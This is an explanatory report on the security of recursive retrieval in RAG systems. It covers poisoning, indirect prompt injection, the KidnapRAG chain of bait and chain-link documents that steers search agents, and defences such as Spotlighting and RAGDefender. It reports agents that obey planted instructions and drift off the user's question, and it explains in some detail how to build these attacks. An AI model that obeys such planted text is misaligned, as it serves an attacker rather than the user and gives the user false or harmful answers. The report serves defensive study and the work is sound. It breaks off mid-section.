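# Security risks of recursive retrieval that follows document references in retrieval-augmented generation systems

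## What is recursive retrieval, and what counts as a reference?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and passes that text to a large language model, which uses it to write an answer. Companies use RAG to answer questions about their own manuals, contracts and support tickets, which the model never saw in training. Search assistants use it to answer questions using web pages.

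The simplest retrieval-augmented generation systems search once. A system with recursive retrieval also follows references in the documents it finds, sometimes for several steps, much as a reader follows a footnote. This creates a security problem because whoever writes a fetched document has some influence over what the system fetches next, and that writer may be unknown to both the user and the operator.

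### A single search

*LARAG* (Bolognesi, Estatico and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary RAG system for the documentation of a commercial software platform.

1. A program splits the documents into chunks, here of 800 characters each, with an overlap of 100 characters so that less gets lost at the boundaries.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The system stores the embeddings in an index.
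3. The same model embeds the user's question. The system scores every chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, cos(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), and keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, the "top k". Bolognesi and colleagues used k = 5 and k = 10.
4. The system pastes those chunks and the question into a prompt, and the language model generates the answer.

An invented example shows where this falls short. A maintenance engineer asks how often the P-200 pump needs servicing. One chunk of the pump manual reads, "Servicing the P-200. The pump uses seal kit K7. For intervals see supplier bulletin 14." Only the bulletin gives the interval, in the line "Kit K7: flush and replace every 2,000 operating hours."

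A search using the engineer's question easily finds the manual chunk. The bulletin scores much lower because it never mentions the P-200, pumps or servicing. With k = 5, the other four places go to chunks about installing, starting, storing and wiring the P-200, which are all more similar to the question than the bulletin is. A larger k might include the bulletin. But the bulletin may be on the supplier's website and not in the index, in which case no value of k will retrieve it. In *SoK*, a survey of newer RAG designs, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) state more generally that when an answer depends on several documents with dissimilar embeddings, a single-pass retriever fails to fetch the text that connects them.

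This problem is routine in some kinds of writing. In the legal documents that *CRAwLeR* (2026) examines, one chunk often refers to a second, which refers to a third, and some references lead to other documents. Some references introduce an exception to the rule in the chunk that contains them, so a system that stops at the first chunk would give the rule without its exception.

### The retrieval loop

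Recursive retrieval replaces the single search with a loop. The system searches, reads the results, extracts their references, chooses which to follow, fetches those documents, and repeats the process until a stopping rule applies.

```
queue    = top_k(question), each at depth 0    # the seed documents
seen     = empty set
evidence = empty list

while queue is not empty and budget remains:
    doc, depth = next item in queue
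    if doc is in seen: skip it
    add doc to seen and to evidence
    if depth < max_depth:
        refs = extract_references(doc)
        for ref in choose(refs, at most b of them):
            add fetch(ref) to queue, at depth + 1

answer = generate(question, evidence)
```

The documents from the first search are the seed documents, and each step from one document to another is a hop. How far the loop spreads depends on the depth, which is how many hops it may take from a seed, and the branching (b in the pseudocode), which is how many references it follows from each document. With s seeds and a maximum depth of D, the loop can fetch up to s(1 + b + b² + … + b^D) documents. Five seeds, a branching of three and a depth of two allow 65. The pump example needs only one seed, one reference and one hop, because the manual chunk leads to bulletin 14, which adds the 2,000-hour figure to the model's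 context.

The lines that matter for security are the ones that extract, choose and fetch. A single-pass system searches only from the user's question, but in the loop, what people wrote in the documents also helps determine what the system looks up.

Following more links does not always improve answers. Bolognesi and colleagues extended their system to follow the hyperlinks in the documentation, and scored its answers by F1 on BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of an expert's answer. In one setting, the system started from five seed chunks, followed one link per chunk to a depth of three, and kept three chunks per link. It retrieved 41 chunks on average and scored 0.8007, against 0.8227 for plain search with five chunks. They settled on following one link per chunk to a depth of one and keeping one chunk per link. In a later comparison on twenty questions,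 this setting scored 0.8382, against 0.8378 for plain search with ten chunks. A gap that small on twenty questions is no evidence of better answers, although the link-following system used only about eight chunks.

Researchers use the term "recursive retrieval" inconsistently. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to any process that uses earlier results to refine its search queries, and treats hops through graph-structured data as a separate technique. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as retrieval that can call itself, producing a tree of retrievals. This report uses the term for the loop above, in which fetched documents determine further documents to fetch, and includes graph hops.

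### Four kinds of reference

A reference is anything in a document that leads the system to another document. The pump manual could lead the system to the bulletin in four ways, which differ in who controls the destination.

Hyperlinks are the most familiar kind of reference. In the online edition of the manual, the words "supplier bulletin 14" link to a page on the supplier's website. The system extracts the address, requests the page and reads whatever the supplier's server returns that day. The wording around a link can also matter. The system that Bolognesi and colleagues built stores twelve words of surrounding text with every link. When a link leads to a section with several chunks, the system picks the chunks that best match those twelve words, without comparing them with the user's question at that step. Whoever writes the linking page therefore influences both where the system goes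 and which chunks it picks there. This is fairly safe in their system because it discards any link that does not resolve to a chunk already in the company's own documentation.

An index pointer is a stored identifier that connects one record in an index to another. LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for building RAG systems, has a retriever that follows these pointers. LlamaIndex's guide *Recursive Retriever + Node References* splits a long paper into large chunks, splits those into smaller ones, and gives each small chunk a pointer to its parent. When the search matches a small chunk, the retriever follows the pointer and returns the large one, so that the model gets more context. Summaries of a chunk, or questions that the chunk answers, can also carry pointers to it.

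A reference can also point to a program. In LlamaIndex's *Recursive Retriever + Query Engine Demo*, a one-sentence summary of a table in an article about billionaires points to a query engine, which answers questions by running code on the table. A plain index could not answer how many billionaires there were in 2009, but the recursive retriever reached the table and returned 793. The guide warns that this query engine allows arbitrary code to run on the machine.

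How much a document's author can do with an index pointer depends on where the pointers come from. The retriever's source code, included in LlamaIndex's reference page *Recursive*, looks up every identifier in dictionaries supplied by the developer and raises an error if it cannot find one, so a sentence in a document cannot add a new destination. Other systems derive the pointers from the text. For the pump, an indexing program would recognise the phrase "see supplier bulletin 14" and attach the identifier of the bulletin's record to the manual chunk. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) does something similar with a United Nations regulation, turning a phrase such as "the following table" into a pointer to the table and expanding at most 50 nodes per chunk. *LEDGER* (2026), which works on technical documents, is stricter. Its extraction prompt accepts only explicit references to a known identifier,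 such as "Section 2.1", and rejects looser ones such as "the matrix operation discussed earlier". In designs like these, an author can influence the pointers, but only towards records already in the index.

Shared entities connect documents even when no one has written a reference. A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes stand for things such as parts, people or companies, and whose edges record how they relate. The manual and the bulletin both mention seal kit K7, so the software that builds the graph links both to a single K7 node, and a retriever that starts at the manual can reach the bulletin through it. This would work even if the manual didn't mention bulletin 14. Any later document that mentions K7 can also become a neighbour of the manual, and the manual's author has no control over this.

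Finally, the model can make the reference itself. It reads "see supplier bulletin 14" and sends a new query to the search engine, perhaps "supplier bulletin 14 K7 service interval". The manual supplies only a name, and the ranking of the search results determines which document the model treats as bulletin 14. Any other document that matches those words could rank above the real bulletin, including one that somebody wrote to match them. Mishra and colleagues describe several methods of this type. In Self-Ask, the model writes follow-up questions and sends them to a search engine, and in IRCoT, it alternates between reasoning steps and searches, using its reasoning so far to decide what to look up.

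### Who picks the next hop, and when

Whatever kind of reference a system follows, its designers have two further choices to make. One is whether a fixed rule or the language model picks the next hop. A fixed rule, such as "follow the first link in every chunk, one hop deep", is predictable, so an operator can work out in advance how far retrieval will go. A model can skip an irrelevant link and follow a promising one, but its choice depends on everything it has read, including text that an outsider wrote to influence it.

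In agentic RAG, the model runs the whole process. Mishra and colleagues define it by a control policy under which the model chooses at each step to retrieve, reason, use another tool or stop, up to a maximum number of steps. In their notation, the system draws its next action a_t from a policy π(a_t | M_t), where M_t is the working memory at step t. The memory starts with the user's question, and each retrieval adds its results to M_t to form M_{t+1}. A planted sentence that enters the memory at step two is therefore an input to every later decision, unless the system prunes it. Agentic RAG and recursive retrieval overlap but are not the same. The LlamaIndex retriever is recursive and needs no model to pick its hops. An agent that only rewords the user's question and searches again, ignoring what it found, is not following references.

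Some products combine a rule with the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a tool that lets the company's Claude models open web pages. Claude decides when to fetch, but it can only fetch addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so it cannot fetch one it has made up. Those addresses include the ones in earlier search and fetch results, so Claude can follow a link on a page it has just read. The tool has no default limit on the number of fetches, though developers can set one.

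The other choice is whether the system follows links when it builds the index or when a user asks a question. LangChain, another open-source framework, offers a loader that starts from one web page and collects linked pages, down to a set depth, for a developer to index. If the pump manual were the starting page, bulletin 14 could already be in the index before the engineer asked anything. Indexing linked pages in advance lets the operator inspect them first, but a bad page stays available to every later question until somebody removes it. A system that follows links at question time gets the current version of the bulletin, but nobody has checked that version, and the supplier's server could return something different to the next user. Bolognesi and colleagues combine the two approaches by extracting links while building the index and following them only when a question arrives.

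### Who can write to a source

Two attacks on RAG come up throughout the research. Poisoning means planting documents in a source so that the system retrieves them and they change the result. To produce a simple poisoned answer, a document must both rank high enough to be retrieved and push the model towards the answer the attacker wants. A forged bulletin 14 that gives the interval as 20,000 hours would be an example. Indirect prompt injection is text in retrieved content that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line in the bulletin telling the assistant to report that the pump needs no servicing. It is "indirect" because the instruction arrives in retrieved content and the attacker doesn't type it into the system. A single document can do both, but a poisoned document need not contain an instruction, since the forged bulletin works by stating a false interval.

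Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, stress that an attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's prompt for either of these. The attacker does need a way to put text where the system will look. Of the 64 papers in the survey that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval.

Getting text into a document is often easy. Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let anyone comment on other people's pages. Posting on a forum or editing a wiki may require only an account. Inside a company, colleagues can edit shared folders and project pages, and customers can add text to the support system by email. Suppliers provide manuals, bulletins and price lists that staff upload without reading closely. Most of these people have no bad intentions, but an attacker who takes over one of their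 accounts can write to the same places.

References make this list longer. The operator of the pump assistant may have checked the manual carefully and may have good reason to trust the manufacturer, but the bulletin is on a different company's website, which the operator never reviewed. If that company goes out of business and its web address lapses, somebody else can register the address and publish a new bulletin 14, and the link in the manual will lead to it.

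## What does an attacker gain over single-pass retrieval?

The link in the manual takes the system to the supplier's lapsed web address, so an attacker who registers that address doesn't have to write a page that resembles the engineer's question. On a single-pass system, the attacker would have to get the forged bulletin into the search results. Research on single-pass attacks gives a baseline for judging what recursion adds.

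### Poisoning a single search

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions a poisoned passage must meet. It must rank in the top k for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and it must get the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false passage might rank too low to be retrieved.

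The planted text P consists of two parts, S followed by I. S is the question, copied word for word. GPT-4 writes I, a passage of about thirty words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives I to a model as its only evidence and asks GPT-4 for a new version if the model doesn't produce the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the planted text repeats the question and then reports that Tim Cook left Apple to run OpenAI. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, the language model or the other documents. In a second version, the attacker knows the retriever's internal parameters and uses them to adjust S, but this did no better against Google's PaLM 2, the main model tested.

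Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. For each collection, they chose 100 questions, planted five texts per question, and let the system retrieve five. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, the system always retrieved planted texts that contained only the copied question, but the attack then succeeded only 3% of the time. With texts that contained only the false passage, it succeeded 69% of the time, because the system retrieved only about half of them.

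Those rates are high partly because the planted texts took nearly all five places, so the model usually saw little or no genuine evidence. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

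A single planted text among four genuine ones still succeeded about half the time.

Later work has focused on making a single planted text more effective. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one planted text per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept that limit and wrote each text as a false news update. The text acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that made it obsolete, and then names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In their example, a passage says that cast lists credited Greg Wise as Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts gave the part to Hugh Grant.

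This attack succeeded between 61% and 91% of the time, depending on the collection and model. Zou and colleagues' method succeeded 22% to 46% of the time when Lu and colleagues limited it to one planted text per question. Higher ranking doesn't explain the difference, because on Natural Questions a planted text came first in only 47% of searches with the newer method, compared with 90% with the older one. This suggests that a persuasive text can succeed from a lower position.

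The tests behind these rates were small. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was planted. On MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 genuine passages, the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, each result came from one run, and Lu and colleagues tested no defences. Their experiments show that one well-written document can be enough for an attack to succeed, but they don't give a reliable success rate for a large commercial system.

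Xu and colleagues warn against ranking success rates from different papers, because the attackers have different goals, budgets and access. For example, they contrast the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for known questions with a score of 0.49, which measures something different, from an attack that shifts a system's stance across a whole topic. Their survey also shows that only four of the 56 papers that mainly present defences work on keeping bad content out of the document store or tracing it once it is there.

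### What the attacker has to know

Planted text can also carry an instruction. In *HIJACKRAG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) combined a copy of the question, text that pulls the model away from its task, and a command to print a chosen phrase. They suggest the command could instead ask the model to reveal its prompt or persuade users to give their ages. The table compares the assumptions behind these attacks with those behind a forged page that the system reaches by following a reference.

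| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker plants | What the planted text must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | The question, and in one version the retriever | Five texts per question in the main tests | Rank in the top k and support a false answer |
| Lu and colleagues | The question | One text per question | Rank in the top k and present a false answer as an update |
| Zhang and colleagues | The question and the retriever's design, and in one version its parameters | A few texts per question | Rank in the top k and give an instruction |
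| Forged page behind a reference | A page that the system is likely to fetch | One page or a chain of pages | Be reachable from that page, then state a falsehood, give an instruction or lead further |

The first three attackers choose their questions in advance. This limits them, because an attacker seldom knows exactly what a stranger will ask. Xu and colleagues count 31 of 64 attacks that try to avoid this limit by targeting unknown future questions or records the attacker has not yet identified. Only two of the 56 defence papers address attacks of that scope.

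An attacker can also use a reference to get around the restriction. Anyone who controls bulletin 14 can influence the answer to every question that leads the system to the manual chunk, whether the engineer asks about service intervals, seal kits or maintenance costs. By contrast, the texts that Zou and colleagues planted for their target questions were retrieved for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers.

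### What following references changes

In single-pass retrieval, the planted text P has to be in top_k(Q), the results for the user's question Q. In recursive retrieval, the system only has to reach P from top_k(Q) within the allowed number of hops. Some document still has to match the question, but it can be a legitimate one that somebody else wrote. The forged bulletin can contain only "Kit K7: flush and replace every 20,000 operating hours". It doesn't need a copy of the engineer's question at the top, which a reviewer might notice.

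An attacker can also split the attack across documents. Suppose a forum post about the P-200 says, "The current interval for kit K7 is in service note 22", and a separate page called service note 22 gives the interval as 20,000 hours. A filter that inspects each document separately might pass both, because the post contains no false interval and the note doesn't mention the pump or tell the model to do anything. In a single-pass system, the note would have no effect unless it ranked well for the engineer's question. A recursive system can reach it by following the reference in the post. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built chains of this kind against search agents in *KidnapRAG*, with separate documents to attract the first search, keep the agent on the path and supply the final answer.

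Longer chains are more likely to fail, because every step has to work. If the system follows each planted reference with a probability of 80%, a chain of three references succeeds 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. The attacker can improve those odds by planting several entry points to the same chain.

For some systems, the most important change is that documents can affect what the system does. In plain single-pass RAG, the search ends before the model reads anything, so a planted text can only influence the answer. When a recursive system follows a link, it sends a request to an address that the page's author chose and uses part of its time and page budget there. That request might go to an internal server, or the linked pages might generate new links indefinitely. An agent with other tools may take further actions because of what it reads. Xu and colleagues also describe attacks that plant records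 in an agent's long-term memory, where they can affect searches and actions in later sessions.

### How much of the reading one hostile page can supply

Branching determines how many documents one hostile seed can bring in. In the hypothetical 65-document system from the previous section, which has five seeds, follows three links per page and goes to a depth of two, each seed accounts for 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 documents, including itself. If one seed is hostile and every link followed below it leads to another hostile page, the attacker supplies 13 of the 65 documents, or 20%, the same share as one hostile result among five in a single-pass search.

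The shares match because the same cap applies to every seed. If there are s seeds and the retriever follows the same number of links on every page, each seed contributes 1/s of the documents at any depth.

Without a cap, the page's author decides how many links the system follows. Suppose honest pages still have three links each but hostile pages have twenty. The hostile seed now yields 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 documents, while the four honest seeds yield 52. The attacker therefore supplies 421 of the 473 documents, or 89%. A short program can easily generate a different page for every address.

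A limit on the total number of pages gives only partial protection. Suppose the system stops after 65 pages and works through its queue in order, as in the pseudocode in the previous section. It reads the five seeds and then all 32 pages that they link to, which leaves room for 28 more. If the hostile seed was first in the queue, its descendants take all 28 places.

| Illustration | Hostile documents | All documents | Hostile share |
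|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, one hostile result | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Depth two, three links per page | 13 | 65 | 20% |
| No cap, twenty links per hostile page | 421 | 473 | 89% |
| No cap, 65 pages in total, hostile seed first | 49 | 65 | 75% |
| No cap, 65 pages in total, hostile seed last | 21 | 65 | 32% |
| Three links per page, one hostile link on an honest seed | 4 | 65 | 6% |

The total limit restricts how many pages a search reads, but pages reached from one seed can still displace those reached from the others. A cap on links per page prevents this, as would dividing the 65 places equally, with thirteen for each seed. Neither measure makes hostile pages less harmful, and an attacker who gets two of the five seeds would still supply 40% of the pages read. As the last row shows, an attacker gains more from a seed than from a page one hop away, because links from that page can be followed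 for only one more hop.

These figures count pages fetched. A system that scores each page against the question before passing it to the model would discard some of them, including hostile pages that have little to do with the question.

Even with the cap, the number of hostile documents rises from one to thirteen while their share stays at 20%. This increase matters if models respond to the number of planted texts rather than their proportion. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave several models one planted passage and a growing number of genuine passages from the same collection. The extra passages hardly improved the answers. They suggest that the number of planted passages may matter more than their share, at least when the system retrieves few passages. If so, thirteen hostile documents among 65 would do more damage than one among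 five.

Zou and colleagues found a larger effect from adding genuine text. On HotpotQA, attack success was 99% when the system retrieved five texts, all of them planted, and 41% when it retrieved 50, five of them planted. Because the first condition included no genuine text, a fairer comparison is with one planted text among five, which succeeded 54% of the time. Going from one in five to five in 50 halved the share of planted texts and multiplied their number by five, and success fell from 54% to 41%. Both the number and the share therefore seem to matter, but the experiments don't show how much each one does.

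### Repeated exposure

A system that searches several times also gives planted documents several chances to appear. If each search has a probability p of returning one, the chance that at least one of n independent searches does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p is 5%, the chance over ten searches is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Independence between searches is a strong assumption. If an agent keeps rewording the same question and gets nearly the same results, its chance of retrieving a planted document stays close to 5%. If its searches cover different subjects and sites, the chance can rise towards 50%, the sum of ten 5% chances. Once the agent has retrieved a planted document, the chance for each later search may no longer be 5%, because that document can lead the agent to others.

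A system may also retrieve a planted document without accepting its claims. In the experiment with five retrieved texts, a single planted text failed about half the time, and more searching gives the system more chances to detect that it is false.

### When further searching helps the user

The same arithmetic applies to correct evidence. If each search has a 30% chance of finding a document with the right answer, ten independent searches will find at least one about 97% of the time. A model that retrieves the false answer in a single search will often have nothing to compare it with, but after ten searches it will usually have retrieved both answers, and the outcome depends on which one it accepts.

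Su and colleagues diluted the planted text with passages that were related to the question but did not necessarily answer it. Adding passages written to lead to the correct answer consistently offset the planted text, and helped most when there were many planted passages. Reading more text therefore offers little protection unless some of it contains the right answer.

Tests on agents also suggest that repeated searching can weaken a simple attack. Zou and colleagues tried their planted texts on a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching and writes its own queries. Success fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. The agent may have found better evidence, or it may have retrieved fewer planted texts because its queries differed from the questions copied into them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Choi and colleagues reduced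 the mismatch by fitting the planted texts to the agents' own queries, and the same method succeeded in at most 10% of trials. However, they were trying to produce a harmful response, which a model may resist more than an ordinary false fact, so the results are not directly comparable.

Further searching is most likely to help against an attacker when the system keeps returning to the user's question, the answer appears in several places the attacker doesn't control, and the model compares conflicting documents carefully. For example, a planted page about the director of a famous film would have to compete with encyclopedias, reviews and cast lists.

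The attacker has the advantage when the planted document determines the next search, because the later results then come from places the attacker chose. Ten pages that agree provide little confirmation if one person wrote them all. The attacker also has the advantage when no other source exists. In the pump example, only the supplier publishes the service interval, so further searches may only find more pages that refer the engineer to bulletin 14. If fetching the page causes the harm, as with a request to an internal server, correct evidence found later can't prevent it.

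## Can planted documents steer the search away from the user's question?

An agent that searches repeatedly can recover from a planted document, either by detecting that the document conflicts with other results or by going on to the next part of the question. In KidnapRAG, an attack Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, the attacker tries to prevent this by planting a series of documents. Each one suggests what to search for next, until the agent is reading only pages the attacker wrote.

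### How the detour works

The attacker first asks the system the target question and watches the searches it makes. Several commercial research agents show these searches to users, which gives the attacker a list of queries to aim at.

For each of those queries, the attacker writes "bait" documents. Like the texts that Zou and colleagues planted, each one starts with a copy of the query. It also contains the terms that the agent expects to find in an answer, but presents them as errors and recommends a different search for what the user wants. That search leads to a "chain-link" document, which encourages the agent to continue and recommends another search. After up to four chain-links, the agent reaches a final document that orders it to print the attacker's answer and stop. The whole series is indirect prompt injection, but the instructions before the last step only concern what to search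 for.

The bait recommends searches for something that doesn't exist. In one example, the user asks whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. The bait disputes that Broughtonia is a valid genus and tells the agent to search for a famous quotation by a person Choi and colleagues made up.

An attacker can make planted documents rank highly by inventing their subject. A page about orchids has to compete with pages from encyclopedias and plant nurseries, but nobody else has written about the made-up person, so a retriever that returns the five closest documents will return the attacker's. Choi and colleagues wrote five versions of every document in the chain, enough to fill all five search results for one of the agents they tested. Only the bait has to fit a particular question, so the attacker can write the rest of the chain once and reuse it.

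### Results on two agents

Choi and colleagues attacked two agent designs, both running on models that anyone can download. They ran ReAct, which Zou and colleagues had also attacked, with Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They ran WebThinker, which suits models trained to reason at length before answering, with QwQ-32B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1.

Choi and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, three collections in which most answers require facts from several documents. The agents searched 5.2 million documents for HotpotQA, 48,315 for MuSiQue and 125,760 for 2WikiMultihopQA. An attack succeeded if the final response contained the attacker's chosen text, a harmful phrase that the researchers withheld from the paper.

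The comparison included seven existing attacks. Five put the attacker's instruction directly into the retrieved document. The Naive attack, for instance, contains only the instruction, while Fake Completion adds a false statement that the original task is already finished. The other two were the method of Zou and colleagues and an attack called PARADOX. Every attack used five planted documents per observed query, each beginning with that query. The table gives KidnapRAG's success rate, with that of the best existing attack in brackets.

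| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen | 39% (35%) | 66% (61%) | 54% (53%) |
| ReAct, Llama | 64% (16%) | 78% (21%) | 62% (18%) |
| WebThinker, QwQ | 51% (4%) | 57% (18%) | 46% (8%) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek | 23% (9%) | 53% (7%) | 39% (10%) |

KidnapRAG came first in all twelve combinations, usually by a wide margin, but on Qwen, Fake Completion came within five points on every collection. Choi and colleagues resampled the questions to estimate the uncertainty and found no statistically significant difference between the two attacks on this model. In a second round of trials, with a database command as the attacker's response, one of the simple attacks beat KidnapRAG on HotpotQA with Qwen, by 42% to 39%. Fake Completion almost never worked on Llama or DeepSeek, however, so an agent's ability to recover from a single planted document depends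 heavily on its model.

In the logs for the orchid question, Qwen recovered after reading a page that ordered it to cancel all its previous instructions. It reasoned that it needed to focus on the original question and searched for the second plant. After reading a page that disputed the correct answer, it noted the conflicting information and ran the same search. With KidnapRAG, it ran the recommended search instead, and on its sixth search it retrieved the final document and printed the attacker's phrase.

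Some of WebThinker's resistance to the simpler attacks may come from its models rather than from repeated searching. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested single-pass systems and found that reasoning models resisted ordinary planted falsehoods better than standard models. When they wrote the planted documents in the style of the model's own reasoning, attack success on the reasoning systems rose by 10%.

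### Is the chain responsible?

KidnapRAG might have succeeded because its text was more forceful than that of the other attacks, whether or not the agent read it in stages. To check this, Choi and colleagues removed each kind of document in turn, and then merged all three kinds into a single document with the same content. These are the success rates on HotpotQA:

| Planted documents | Qwen | Llama | QwQ | DeepSeek |
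|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 39% | 64% | 51% | 23% |
| No bait | 21% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| No chain-links | 28% | 51% | 19% | 3% |
| No final document | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All merged into one | 12% | 19% | 6% | 5% |

Merging the documents cut the attack's success rate from 39% to 12% with Qwen and from 51% to 6% with QwQ. It also lowered success in the other ten combinations of model and collection. This is good evidence that the sequence matters, though it doesn't show why. With the merged document, the agent sees the instruction to print a harmful phrase at the start, when it has only worked on the user's question. The full chain also exposes the agent to more planted pages. Either difference could explain part of the gap. A sequence isn't always necessary, since the merged document still succeeded 41% of the time on MuSiQue with Qwen.

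The zeros in the table are expected, because only the final document contains the attacker's phrase. But on HotpotQA, planting only the bait and chain-links still cut the share of Qwen's responses that contained the correct answer, from 68% without an attack to 24%. QwQ's share fell much less, from 71% to 61%. An attacker who only wants to stop users getting an answer may not need a final document.

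On HotpotQA, longer chains mostly succeeded more often, although the previous section's arithmetic suggested they should fail more often. Going from no chain-links to two raised success from 28% to 35% for Qwen, 51% to 61% for Llama, 19% to 45% for QwQ and 3% to 18% for DeepSeek. Beyond two, additional links brought smaller gains and sometimes losses, and QwQ dropped from 51% with three chain-links to 31% with four. The early steps probably reduce the attacker's success so little because the subject is invented. Once the agent accepts the first detour, its next search can hardly find anything except the attacker's pages.

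Research on a related attack suggests why the extra pages might help. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a malicious tool with an instruction to use it whenever a certain corrupted string appeared. They then planted the string in a search result during a 20-round task. A large Qwen model sometimes used the tool in early rounds, but its rate soon fell to nearly zero. A smaller one ignored the string from the beginning. When the researchers started the smaller model's reasoning with a phrase about corrupted text, it used the tool about 90% of the time or more, even in late rounds. The agents had read the string but weren't using it in their reasoning. Chain-link documents may work by raising the attacker's subject again at every step, although Zhou and colleagues studied tools, not chains of retrieved documents.

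Choi and colleagues didn't fully separate the effect of a chain's length from the effect of its wording. Their one-link chain used a text that appears second in the longer chains. On MuSiQue with Llama, adding that link lowered success from 64% to 38%, while a chain of two links raised it to 78%. The drop could have occurred because that one document fit poorly.

The main results also use the chain length that worked best for each model and collection, chosen on the same questions used to measure success, which slightly inflates KidnapRAG's success rates. With two chain-links every time, the rates would have ranged from 18% to 78%, and none would have dropped by more than eight points. With Qwen, however, KidnapRAG would only have tied with Fake Completion on HotpotQA and would have done worse on 2WikiMultihopQA.

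### When the attacker can't see the searches

Some services hide their reasoning and search queries, which makes the attack harder but does not stop it. When Choi and colleagues tested this condition on WebThinker with QwQ, the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 38% on HotpotQA, from 57% to 30% on MuSiQue and from 46% to 36% on 2WikiMultihopQA. With DeepSeek, it stayed at 23% on HotpotQA and fell to 33% on MuSiQue and 24% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The strongest existing attacks never exceeded 14% under the same condition. The attacker in these trials still knew the user's question.

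### Defences applied at each search

Choi and colleagues tried three defences, applying each one every time the agent searched. Sandwich repeats the user's task after the retrieved text. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. RAGDefender filters out documents it classes as poisoned before the model reads them. The table shows KidnapRAG's success on HotpotQA, with the share of responses containing the correct answer in brackets.

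| Model | No attack | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | (68%) | 39% (20%) | 28% (27%) | 28% (24%) | 47% (26%) |
| Llama | (75%) | 64% (20%) | 66% (16%) | 22% (11%) | 40% (41%) |
| QwQ | (71%) | 51% (35%) | 18% (57%) | 17% (57%) | 10% (67%) |
| DeepSeek | (68%) | 23% (46%) | 14% (43%) | 20% (46%) | 4% (54%) |

The best result came from RAGDefender with QwQ, which cut attack success to 10% and restored correct answers almost to their normal level. With Qwen, the same filter raised attack success on all three collections, including from 66% to 74% on MuSiQue. Sandwich also raised attack success with Llama, from 62% to 73% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Spotlighting was the only defence that reduced attack success in all twelve combinations.

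A defense can make attacks less successful without helping the agent answer the user's question. With Llama, Spotlighting reduced attack success from 64% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 20% to 11%. The agent usually neither printed the attacker's phrase nor answered the question correctly. Counting only successful attacks would not have revealed the drop in correct answers.

Checking for harmful content is a poor way to catch a detour made up of harmless-looking searches. Choi and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on the agents' reasoning up to the point where they retrieved the document with the attacker's order. For ReAct with Qwen on HotpotQA, it flagged at least 77% of the runs for every existing attack and none for KidnapRAG.

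Watching for a change of subject isn't a reliable way to detect an attack either. Choi and colleagues measured how far each attacked run strayed from the agent's normal reasoning on the same question. Across 1,200 runs, this distance had a correlation of only 0.28 with attack success, and only 0.10 for WebThinker. Movement towards the attacker's answer predicted success better, with an overall correlation of 0.64, but an operator can't measure it without knowing that answer.

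### What the attacker needed

These trials gave the attacker several advantages. An attacker would need 20 bait documents for an agent that makes four searches per question, and a new set for each question. The chain needs up to 25 more documents, which the existing attacks did not include. Every bait document copies a query exactly, which works best if the agent repeats the searches that the attacker observed. Choi and colleagues ran ReAct at temperature zero, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, but commercial agents may phrase their searches differently each time.

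They also assumed that a search engine would index the planted pages. On the open web, a new page on an unknown site might never appear in the results for an ordinary query, and the chain can't start unless the agent finds the first planted page. The later pages face much less competition, but a search engine still has to index them.

Finally, the models date from 2024 and early 2025. ReAct could write only 100 tokens, or a few sentences, at each step, which left it little room to examine a suspicious page. The results show that a chain of documents can take over an agent, but they don't give a success rate for current commercial systems.

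### Steering without instructions

KidnapRAG depends on the agent obeying commands in retrieved text, so better training against prompt injection might stop it. Two other groups have tested attacks in which planted documents influence the search without giving any commands.

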